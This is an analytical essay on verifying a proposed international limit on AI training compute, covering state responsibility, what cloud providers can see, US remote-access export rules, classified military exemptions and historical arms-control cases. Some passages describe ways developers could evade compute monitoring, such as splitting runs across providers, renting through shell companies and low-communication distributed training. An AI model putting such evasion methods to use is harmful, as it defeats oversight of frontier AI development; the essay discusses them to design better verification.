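Owning a cloud company does not by itself make a government responsible for how the company's chips are used. A state-owned company that rents out chips is doing ordinary business, unless the government uses its ownership to direct a particular job. The test for control is also demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they happened. By the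 same test, a government that subsidised a data centre would not be responsible for a prohibited training run there unless it had ordered or controlled the run.

### The duty to prevent and investigate

A state can still be in breach because of what it failed to do. In 1980, the International Court of Justice ruled on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants the previous November. It held that the attack was not Iran's own act, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy by doing nothing to stop the militants. It also held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the government kept it going.

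The usual legal standard is due diligence, which requires a state to make a serious effort with the means it has but not to guarantee the result. In 2011 an international tribunal applied this standard to governments that sponsor private companies to mine the deep seabed. Such a government must pass suitable laws and enforce them, and must take more care with riskier activities. A government that does this is not liable just because a company broke the rules. A government with a working licensing system could therefore admit that a company had secretly trained a prohibited model and still have met its own obligations.

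Due diligence can also require an explanation. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and Albania said it did not know who had laid them. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that controlling a territory does not prove knowledge of everything that happens there. But it held that a state asked for an explanation cannot just say it does not know, and may have to say what it did to find out. Outsiders can rarely collect evidence on another state's territory, so the court relied on inference. It found that Albania must have known about the mines because it had watched the channel so closely.

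If an agreement limited training, a state's answer that "a customer rented the chips and we do not know why" would be incomplete by this standard. The state should at least be able to name the customer, produce the contract and describe its investigation.

### Treaties that go further

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states directly responsible for private activity in space. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies to operate there. Under the compromise in Article VI, states bear responsibility for "national activities in outer space", including those of private bodies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision". On the usual reading, a satellite company's conduct counts as its state's conduct even if the government did not control it.

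The treaty does not specify which state must supervise, which can matter when several are involved. In January 2018 an Indian rocket launched four tiny satellites for Swarm Technologies, an American start-up. The US regulator had refused permission because it feared the satellites were too small to track. Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty, but only after the satellites were in orbit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on its members' national laws. Article VII requires each member to set criminal penalties for violations by people and companies on its territory and by its citizens abroad. It does not require members to cover their companies abroad. When a company secretly makes nerve gas, the state is in breach if it lacked the necessary law or did not enforce it.

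The MIRI draft agreement most resembles the chemical treaty. Each party must ban training runs above the limits and "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry them out, and must set up an agency that can impose penalties. Inspectors must also approve larger private runs in advance, which is supervision like that in the space treaty. The draft has no clause that makes every private run the state's own act.

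Article I may require more than due diligence. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, so a state that tried hard and failed might still be in breach. This fits the view of Scher and colleagues that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. But if a government faces the same blame whether or not it investigated, it has less reason to report a violation it discovers. The draft could avoid this by giving a state a defence if it reports the violation promptly, while still requiring it to stop the run.

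Whether a state or a private party is responsible matters less once other states decide to act, because Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against "a State or other actor" trying to build superintelligence. A host government could lose a data centre because of a customer whose work it knew nothing about.

### What cloud providers can see

A government that has to explain a customer's work would probably ask the cloud provider first. The table is based on *Governing Through the Cloud*, which drew partly on interviews with six commercial providers.

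| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly ever |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
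| Code, data and training settings | Normally not | Not applicable |

Billing records alone can rule out some violations. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP at peak 16-bit speed, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Neither is enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the provider would not need further checks to enforce that limit. For larger customers, the provider could compare their declarations with an automatic classification of the workload. *Governing Through the Cloud* likens such checks to a bank's questions about a suspicious payment, and warns that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alarm could lead to a report to the authorities.

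Compute providers are not always impartial. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their compute. Both the provider and the developer may then gain from a false report. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for such cases.

Privacy rules limit what providers can pass on. Providers normally look at customers' data only with permission, to keep the machines running, or when the law compels them. Laws can also conflict across borders. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 so that it could demand data from American providers even when they store it abroad. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. China's Data Security Law bars companies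 from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

One proposal is that the provider report to the customer's home government, which would share some of the information with other governments. This might work between allies, but a home government that had ordered the training run would receive the evidence against itself. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by collecting billing and hardware records directly, since these usually show how much a customer computed without revealing the content.

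### Runs split across providers

A developer can split a training run into successive jobs and place them with different providers, so that no provider sees the whole run. If four providers each hosted 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training for the same new model, the total would be twice the MIRI draft's limit, but each provider would see only a quarter of it.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers pool records linked to each customer's identity. Their method has three steps:

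1. Software checks whether each job exceeds set levels of total compute, speed and traffic between servers. If it exceeds any of them, the software marks it as possible training.
2. It adds up each customer's marked jobs that ran one after another, across all providers.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If any total is high enough for a reportable run, inspectors investigate.

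Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing that training needs. The method allows many false alarms so that it misses few real training runs. They support it by reasoning through possible ways to cheat, but did not test it on real records.

Simultaneous jobs are harder to link if they rarely communicate. Researchers have trained small models across separate servers with about 500 times less communication than usual. If two sites training a 70-billion-parameter model together would normally exchange 140 gigabytes of corrections every ten seconds, then with 500 times less communication each would still send about 73 terabytes in a month. That is more than three times the text in the 10-trillion-token inference ledger. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently and be combined at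 the end.

The method would also be harder to use under the MIRI draft. The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft's limit is a hundred times lower, and a thousand H100s could reach it in a month, so many more companies would have to share records. The developer could also rent through shell companies in different countries. Software that adds up jobs by customer would treat them as separate customers unless the providers had traced who owned each company.

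### The American rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, a US export-control rule has required companies to make some of these checks. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers advanced AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will provide significant compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions.

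Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. They must also watch for changes, because a data centre that later starts serving such customers on a large scale needs a licence too. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The threshold for "significant" compute is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster. But 758 H100s at 40% utilisation could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

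The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, which a provider can investigate without seeing any code. It applies to running models as well as training them. Purpose matters for one exception, for commercial recommender systems such as those that suggest products. If a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s and says they are for recommendations, the provider has to judge that claim with little access to the code that would confirm it.

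Other American conditions cover what happens to a model after it is trained. Under a January 2026 policy, exporters can apply to sell some advanced chips to China, but they must list intended remote users in certain countries (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). A cloud company that buys the chips may not transfer models trained on them to users not named in the licence without the US government's approval (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). An AI agreement could use a similar condition to track where a trained model goes.

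### A developer, a data centre and a provider in three states

Suppose a developer in state A rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days. The chips are in state B, and the provider that owns them is based in state C. The developer says it is running an existing model, but the site's power use has the regular rhythm of training. At 40% utilisation the chips could have done 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the MIRI draft.

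| State | What it can know | What it could have to declare | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, home of the developer | The company's owners, staff and funding, and its code and data if the law lets officials demand them | Large training runs that its companies order abroad | What the work was for, and where any new model is |
| B, host of the chips | The number of chips, their power use and network traffic, and what inspectors find on site | The cluster, its operator and its planned uses | The anomaly itself, and access for inspectors |
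| C, home of the provider | Contracts, billing and monitoring records, including those from other countries | Clusters that its companies run abroad, and their largest customers | Whether the provider checked the customer, and what else that customer rented |

Under the general law, the run would be a state's own act only if that state had directed or adopted it. If all three states had joined an agreement, each could breach it by failing to take reasonable steps.

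Under the MIRI draft, B would have to answer first in practice, because the cluster is in its register. It would have 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to clarify it. If the coalition ordered a challenge inspection, B would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft also requires each state to report large runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but does not define jurisdiction. A could be responsible because the developer is its company, and B because the run took place on its territory, so both might report the run, or each might leave it to the other.

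Scher and colleagues consider a similar case in their rules on research, where a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each state to prevent the part that happens within its own jurisdiction. That makes it harder for any state to avoid blame, but it does not determine who must compile a full explanation. When several states take part in launching a satellite, space law has them agree on one to register it. An AI agreement could likewise require one named state to file the declaration for each large job and the others to supply their records.

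B would be the best default, since it can admit inspectors and cut off the power. But five days is a short time to get code and data from a foreign company, so before the job starts, B should require the customer to sign a declaration and agree to disclose its records. This would also make B's explanation easier to believe. A contract that predates the anomaly, payments from A and a prompt suspension of the customer's account would all support it. If the customer turned out to be a shell company funded by one of B's ministries, the same records would suggest that B had directed the run.

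The case is harder if A has not joined the agreement. The draft would let customers from non-member states rent chips in member states under monitoring, but A would have no duty to explain what its company was doing. B and C would have to rely on their own records and whatever the customer agreed to disclose. Scher and colleagues mention the stricter option of banning non-members from renting AI chips at all. Providers would then need to check ownership as carefully as the American rule requires, because a company from A could rent through a subsidiary in a member state.

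## Can a state refuse to explain because the work is classified?

A government asked about its 10,000 chips might reply that they belong to the armed forces and that the work is secret but was not training. The MIRI draft agreement permits much of what an army or intelligence agency would want to do with such a cluster, including running existing models and simulating weapons. The agency would also have good reasons not to describe the work. A rival that saw a log of the agency's questions to a model could learn which places and people its analysts were watching.

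Other states have the most reason to fear military projects. A defence ministry has money, guarded sites and staff who are used to keeping secrets, so a government that decided to break the agreement might well put the work there. If a state could end an inquiry by calling the work classified, every violator would do so. Harack and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in secret, and that a future treaty may have to cover even those uses.

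### Submarine fuel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from building nuclear weapons, but lets them use nuclear energy for other military purposes, chiefly submarine reactors. A navy will not let inspectors study its reactor or follow a submarine on patrol. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from the agency's checks for such a use. The state must still:

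- tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it does not break an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes;
- promise not to use the material for nuclear weapons while it is outside safeguards;
- agree with the IAEA, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply;
- keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material.

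Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The state has to disclose the amount of uranium but can keep the submarine secret.

Nobody had tested the paragraph when Australia joined the AUKUS pact in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help. In June 2026, Australia was still discussing an arrangement with the IAEA, according to the three partners' joint statement in *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). Inspectors had already visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples. The partners say the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused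 declared facilities or hidden other nuclear work. The finished arrangement will go to the IAEA's board "for appropriate action".

Brazil is building its own submarine under a separate safeguards agreement with Argentina, the two countries' joint inspectorate and the IAEA. Article 13 of the agreement provides for "special procedures". Brazil (2026) told the treaty's review conference in May that it had been consulting on these since 2022. It wants the procedures to protect sensitive technical and operational information while still letting the IAEA give assurances that nobody has diverted the fuel. Speaking for Japan, Shimizu (2025) told the IAEA Board of Governors that the talks had accelerated and that the IAEA regularly verified the design information.

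South Korea joined them in September 2026, when it formally asked to begin consultations (The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026)). On 18 November the IAEA's board discussed the three programmes as separate items (the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026)). After more than fifty years, governments still disagree about who should approve the secrecy. China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states should decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel, instead of leaving it to technical talks. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate (Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026)).

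Critics such as Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, object to the exemption itself. Rauf argues in InDepthNews that it creates a two-tier system and undermines equal treatment under the treaty. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has described the technical task more narrowly, saying his inspectors need a way to confirm that the material on board when a submarine leaves port is still there, unchanged, when it returns (Financial News (2026)).

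An AI agreement could copy most of paragraph 14. A state would withdraw a stated number of chips for a stated time and promise not to use them for prohibited training. But the agreement could not copy Grossi's test. If someone removes uranium from a reactor, the uranium is missing afterwards, but a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has run a weather forecast. The model could be on a drive in another city. Inspectors would need an instrument that stayed with the chips throughout, which the exemption was meant to avoid.

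### Shrouds at chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Its duties cover every place under a member's jurisdiction or control, which in the U.S. government's analysis includes military bases abroad. But a site may limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, a practice called managed access. The treaty's Verification Annex lists ways to do this. Staff may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. They may also restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, let inspectors choose a share of the buildings at random to inspect, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room.

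In exchange, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a violation.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a storage tank contains a listed chemical, but the tank is in a hangar with a secret aircraft. The air force covers the aircraft, and the inspectors test the tank with an instrument that shows only whether a listed chemical is present, so they get an answer without learning anything about the aircraft.

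How much effort is "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, and governments had only practice exercises to learn from because there were no challenge inspections in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty's timetable would also be too slow for computing. A state can keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough for 10,000 H100s to finish a run that breaks the MIRI draft's main ban and for staff to erase the disks. The draft's 24-hour deadline is much better.

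At a data centre, managed access might mean covering the screens but letting inspectors count the chips and examine the cables between servers. The best idea to borrow is the restricted sample test, whose equivalent for compute would show only whether the chips had done prohibited training.

### Exclusions that ask for almost nothing

The United States kept a much broader right in its Additional Protocol, an agreement in force since 2009 that gives the IAEA more information and access. It may decline to apply the protocol wherever doing so would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to related places and information. It decides for itself when this exclusion applies, and does not have to offer another way of showing what happens there.

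Other states could accept this exclusion because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so an inspector at an American weapons laboratory would not be looking for a violation. In an agreement that bans large training runs by everyone, including the United States and China, the same exclusion would cover what inspectors were looking for.

Existing AI law also has broad exclusions. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company supplies or uses them. The Act therefore does not require developers to show regulators anything about these systems, although it does apply if someone later uses them for civilian purposes.

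The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not require them to prove this to the other members.

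These exclusions show what governments have insisted on when negotiating about AI, but they are weak precedents for a limit on training. A law against unfair hiring software still protects people if it exempts the army, but a training limit with the same exemption would let the army train the model the limit was meant to prevent.

### How much AI work is classified?

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That June, Anthropic announced models built for national security customers and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would soon have leading AI models on all its classified and unclassified networks. The next month, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the classified networks.

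Most of this classified work is inference, which the MIRI draft allows, but training may follow. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data.

Classified computing hardware is already large enough to matter. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, installed OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer in 2025 and moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 GPUs, each about as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. In November 2025 Amazon announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for US government customers across its top secret, secret and less restricted services. Allowing for cooling and other equipment, this could power roughly 900,000 H100s. Amazon did not say how much of the capacity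 would be for classified work, but even 1% would be about 9,000 chips.

Less is public about China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek's models. Neither government publishes how much compute its classified work uses, which will make it hard for negotiators to set a reasonable allowance.

### Sensitive sites in the MIRI draft

Article VII(5) lets the coalition's technical body vary how it verifies clusters according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. At a sensitive site, it might rely more on automated instruments and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, and note that military and intelligence data centres may exceed 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work. They still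 want proof that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work, so the article applies the same limits to them and changes only how they are checked.

They also warn that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if members think the rules are unfair. The article has no criteria for what makes a site sensitive and no cap on the number of such sites. If the United States declared 50 sensitive sites and China declared 60, each could suspect the other of hiding ordinary data centres among them.

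Classified training data gets less protection than classified buildings. The draft lets the technical body's staff examine the data for any run above 10²² FLOP, including secret data, and the body may refuse the run if access is insufficient. Scher and colleagues say access logs and other precautions should protect classified data from disclosure, but the staff would still see it. An army would probably refuse to allow that. It could instead keep its training below the threshold, which a 70-billion-parameter model reaches only after almost 24 billion tokens, or about 18 billion words. An intelligence agency could therefore do much of the fine-tuning it might want without approval.

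### Exemption, allowance, narrow check or power-off

A full exemption for classified work would be the easiest rule to negotiate. Without one, the American and Chinese armed forces might persuade their governments not to sign. An agreement that covered only companies would still restrict most of today's frontier developers. But a government could move a company's engineers and chips into a classified military program and continue the work there. Each side would have to assume the other was doing this and might feel compelled to do the same. The race would then continue in secret, and outsiders would find it harder to notice accidents.

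A capped allowance would let each state keep a fixed amount of compute that it never has to explain. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can already ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium, well below the 8 kilograms the agency counts as enough for a bomb. The MIRI draft uses similar reasoning to leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. The table shows what a state could do with larger allowances at 40% utilisation.

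| Unexplained H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP (limit for an existing model) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for a new model) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 2,560, as in Venado | 27 hours | 11 days |

Eighty chips could run five copies of DeepSeek-R1, with its 671 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers. That might be enough for an agency's most secret questions, though not for an army's everyday use. If the cap were much higher, a state could secretly break the main ban within weeks. Even a low cap would have to shrink by two-thirds a year if training methods improved at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Allies could also pool their allowances, and 13 countries with 80 chips each would have over a thousand. Inspectors would still have to check that the state had no hidden chips beyond its allowance.

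A narrow check would let the army use far more compute, as long as instruments report whether the army did prohibited training. Telemetry and power readings could show this without revealing any content, as could the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. The MIRI draft allows small training runs, so the check should report whether a run exceeded a limit, not just whether the chips did any training.

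This option fits the purpose of the agreement best, but engineers have not shown that such a check would withstand a hostile government. Even a yes-or-no result can leak information if it is reported daily, and power readings can show when an agency is unusually busy. Armies would also worry that foreign-built instruments contained listening devices. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could delay verification to ease such fears, and should avoid putting AI facilities next to other sensitive equipment. They also want research into data centres in containers, which an army could open to inspection and then move to an undisclosed place under continued monitoring. They are much less hopeful about checking AI inside weapons, but a drone or missile carries too few chips to train a large model.

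False alarms are harder to resolve at a secret site than at a commercial one. A commercial operator could answer an alarm with customer records, but a state would have to reveal part of the secret work or leave the alarm unexplained. The agreement should therefore specify the next steps in advance, perhaps a check with a second instrument, then a re-run on machines inside the site, then managed access by one or two inspectors.

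The last option is to switch the chips off. Article VII(3) of the MIRI draft requires this whenever the technical body finds that current methods cannot give enough assurance, and inspectors or instruments must keep confirming that the chips stay off. Checking an idle chip reveals no secrets about current operations, and the rule gives an army a reason to accept narrow checks. But it also deprives the army of lawful uses of the chips, and a government that felt threatened might switch them back on and expel the inspectors. The technical body's judgement would also be contentious, because a rival could exaggerate its doubts to shut down a military data centre.

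A workable agreement would probably combine these, with a small allowance for the most secret work, narrow checks on everything above that allowance, and a requirement to switch chips off where a state refuses the checks. States would have to arrange all of this before an anomaly occurs. If instruments had monitored the 10,000 chips all month, the state could show that the work contained no prohibited training without saying what the work was. Without those instruments, switching the chips off now would prevent further training but leave the past month unexplained. Managed access might still find saved models or high-speed links between servers, but if it found nothing, the other states would have only the army's word for what the chips had done.

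## How have civilian explanations for suspected weapons work held up?

Governments have often had to decide whether to believe another government's explanation of a secret site. In two of the best-documented cases, Soviet and Iraqi officials gave false civilian explanations. In three others, the United States alleged weapons work, but the evidence did not support the allegation.

### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

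In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19, and American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from it. In 1980, Soviet journals attributed the outbreak to meat from infected animals.

Two Soviet physicians presented a fuller version in the United States in 1988. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) says the physicians described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. All 64 deaths they reported were among the intestinal cases.

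Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, attended those meetings with three of his co-authors on the later paper. They thought the physicians had made a plausible case but wanted more evidence. Much of the account was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that spring. During the outbreak, officials put up posters about uninspected meat, and confiscated and burned such meat at highway checkpoints.

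Meselson had been asking to bring independent scientists to the city, and they finally began work there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. The team instead used a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had drawn up to compensate their families, together with gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They then tested the idea of an airborne leak in four steps:

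1. They mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip that ran about 4 km from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
2. They located six villages where animals had died of anthrax. All six lay along the same line, the furthest 50 km away.
3. They narrowed down the date. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.
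4. They compared the strip with wind readings from the city's airport, which they obtained from an archive in Boulder, Colorado. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 am to 7 pm. It rarely blew that way during the rest of the month.

Sales of contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that autopsies also contradicted the official account, because they showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. The dead livestock had been the best support for the Soviet account, but their location now supported the leak. In the furthest village, the owners of the dead sheep said that no people had caught anthrax.

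Some evidence fit the leak explanation less well. Documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, before the supposed leak, but the team found no record of an anthrax diagnosis. Critics also argued that a leak should have sickened far more people near the compound. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins. They calculated that between 0.3 and 3 km from the source, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4.

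In May 1992, before the map appeared, a newspaper quoted Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin gave no details, and the head of the committee he had set up to oversee chemical and biological disarmament soon expressed doubt.

The map showed where the spores came from, but not why the facility had them. The leak may have been as small as a few milligrams, and officials there said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, gave a different account, telling PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Western inspectors had still not been allowed into the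 facility when Frontline published his account.

### Animal feed at Al Hakam

Al Hakam was a group of about twenty large buildings in the desert, 60 km south-west of Baghdad. According to UNMOVIC (2005), Iraq built it so secretly that the coalition did not recognise it as a weapons site and never bombed it in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created an inspectorate, UNSCOM, the predecessor of UNMOVIC. Iraq declared that it had no such weapons and said Al Hakam was for peaceful products such as single-cell protein, an animal feed made from yeast or other microbes.

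Iraq then put this story into practice. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* records that the plant made about 20 tonnes of protein between 1992 and 1994, mostly from brewery waste, and 40 to 50 tonnes of a bacterial pesticide each year from 1993 to 1995. The plant had about 210 employees by the end of 1995. Baghdad University's agriculture college tested the feed on chickens and approved it. But the plant's director put national demand for the protein at 200,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year, so three years' output met about a ten-thousandth of one year's demand. Many batches of the pesticide failed to kill insects.

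The display of civilian work had some success. One inspection team reported in April 1994 that Al Hakam could not make biological weapons because it lacked the equipment to contain dangerous microbes, according to a former UNSCOM official's memoir summarised in *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007). The team's report infuriated some of its own members. That autumn UNSCOM tried to account for all the equipment and growth medium Iraq had acquired, and the results strengthened its suspicion of Al Hakam, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war.

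Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. UNSCOM (1995) found that an Iraqi government import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals, but by its own figures, hospitals used less than 200 kg a year in total. At that rate, the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

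Neither the quantity nor the type of medium fit the explanation. Hospitals usually buy medium in packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, because it spoils soon after opening, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It lacked the kinds that hospitals used most and included kinds suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq admitted studying for military purposes.

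Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. UNSCOM found evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990, when the health ministry was still buying small packs through its own import division. About 17 tonnes of the medium was missing. Iraq said it had sent this to hospitals in the provinces, and that rioters had then destroyed it and the paperwork. But nobody had resupplied those hospitals, and Iraq still had plenty of the medium in good condition. Iraq also produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the medium, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

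Separate evidence undermined the account of the plant as a feed factory:

- The plans included fine air filters for the animal house, which would be useful for experiments with infectious microbes but unnecessary for feeding trials.
- A potential supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered similar filters for a laboratory building. Iraq denied it, and said it had lost the page of the plans that showed that building's ventilation.
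- Iraq had falsified an import certificate for one of the plant's fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow, by naming a different site as its destination.
- Iraq could not produce a single public announcement of what it said would be one of the world's largest plants of its kind.

In April 1995 UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these items for weapons and used some of them. It had shown that the medium was not for hospitals but could not yet show what Iraq had made with it.

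UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq conceded the rest in stages. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing large quantities of two biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting any into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing growth medium. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding this, and UNSCOM then took possession of a large cache of documents.

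Iraq now said that Al Hakam had made about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. Physical evidence later supported the admission. UNMOVIC reports that anthrax from a dump at the site was the same strain as anthrax in bombs that Iraq dug up in 2003. Iraqi workers under UN supervision blew up every building and set key equipment in concrete, and the United Nations (1996) announced on 20 June 1996 that the destruction was complete.

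### A ship, a medicine factory and aluminium tubes

In the summer of 1993, the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Thiodiglycol is an ink solvent that is also used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride is used to make nerve gas. China denied that either chemical was on board. The American evidence was secret intelligence, so outsiders could not assess it. The US Navy followed the ship until the two governments and Saudi Arabia agreed on a compromise that the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) called "novel and complex". Saudi officials would lead a search in the port of Dammam.

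The search covered the ship's 600 containers and found neither chemical, as the State Department admitted in early September (the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). China demanded an apology, but the United States refused, saying it had acted in good faith. The search established what the ship was carrying, but not whether anyone had ever planned to ship the chemicals.

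The al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, Sudan, got no such inspection. American cruise missiles destroyed it on 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. US officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to production of the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. It reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Officials also said at first that they knew of no medicines made there.

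Sudan replied that al-Shifa made only medicines, and asked the UN Security Council to send investigators. The United States opposed this. Journalists and foreign visitors found medicines in the ruins, and the UN had approved a contract for the factory to supply veterinary drugs to Iraq. The owner, Salah Idris, had bought the factory only months before the strike, which US officials had not known when they chose the target. Idris hired an American chemist, Thomas Tullius, whose samples from the site contained no trace of EMPTA. In 1999 the United States unfroze Idris's bank accounts instead of defending the freeze in court.

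Clinton administration officials kept defending the attack, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's view. The accusation is therefore unsupported, though nobody has conclusively disproved it. Tullius took his samples months after the explosions, for a client with a claim against the US government. An inspection before the attack would have provided much better evidence.

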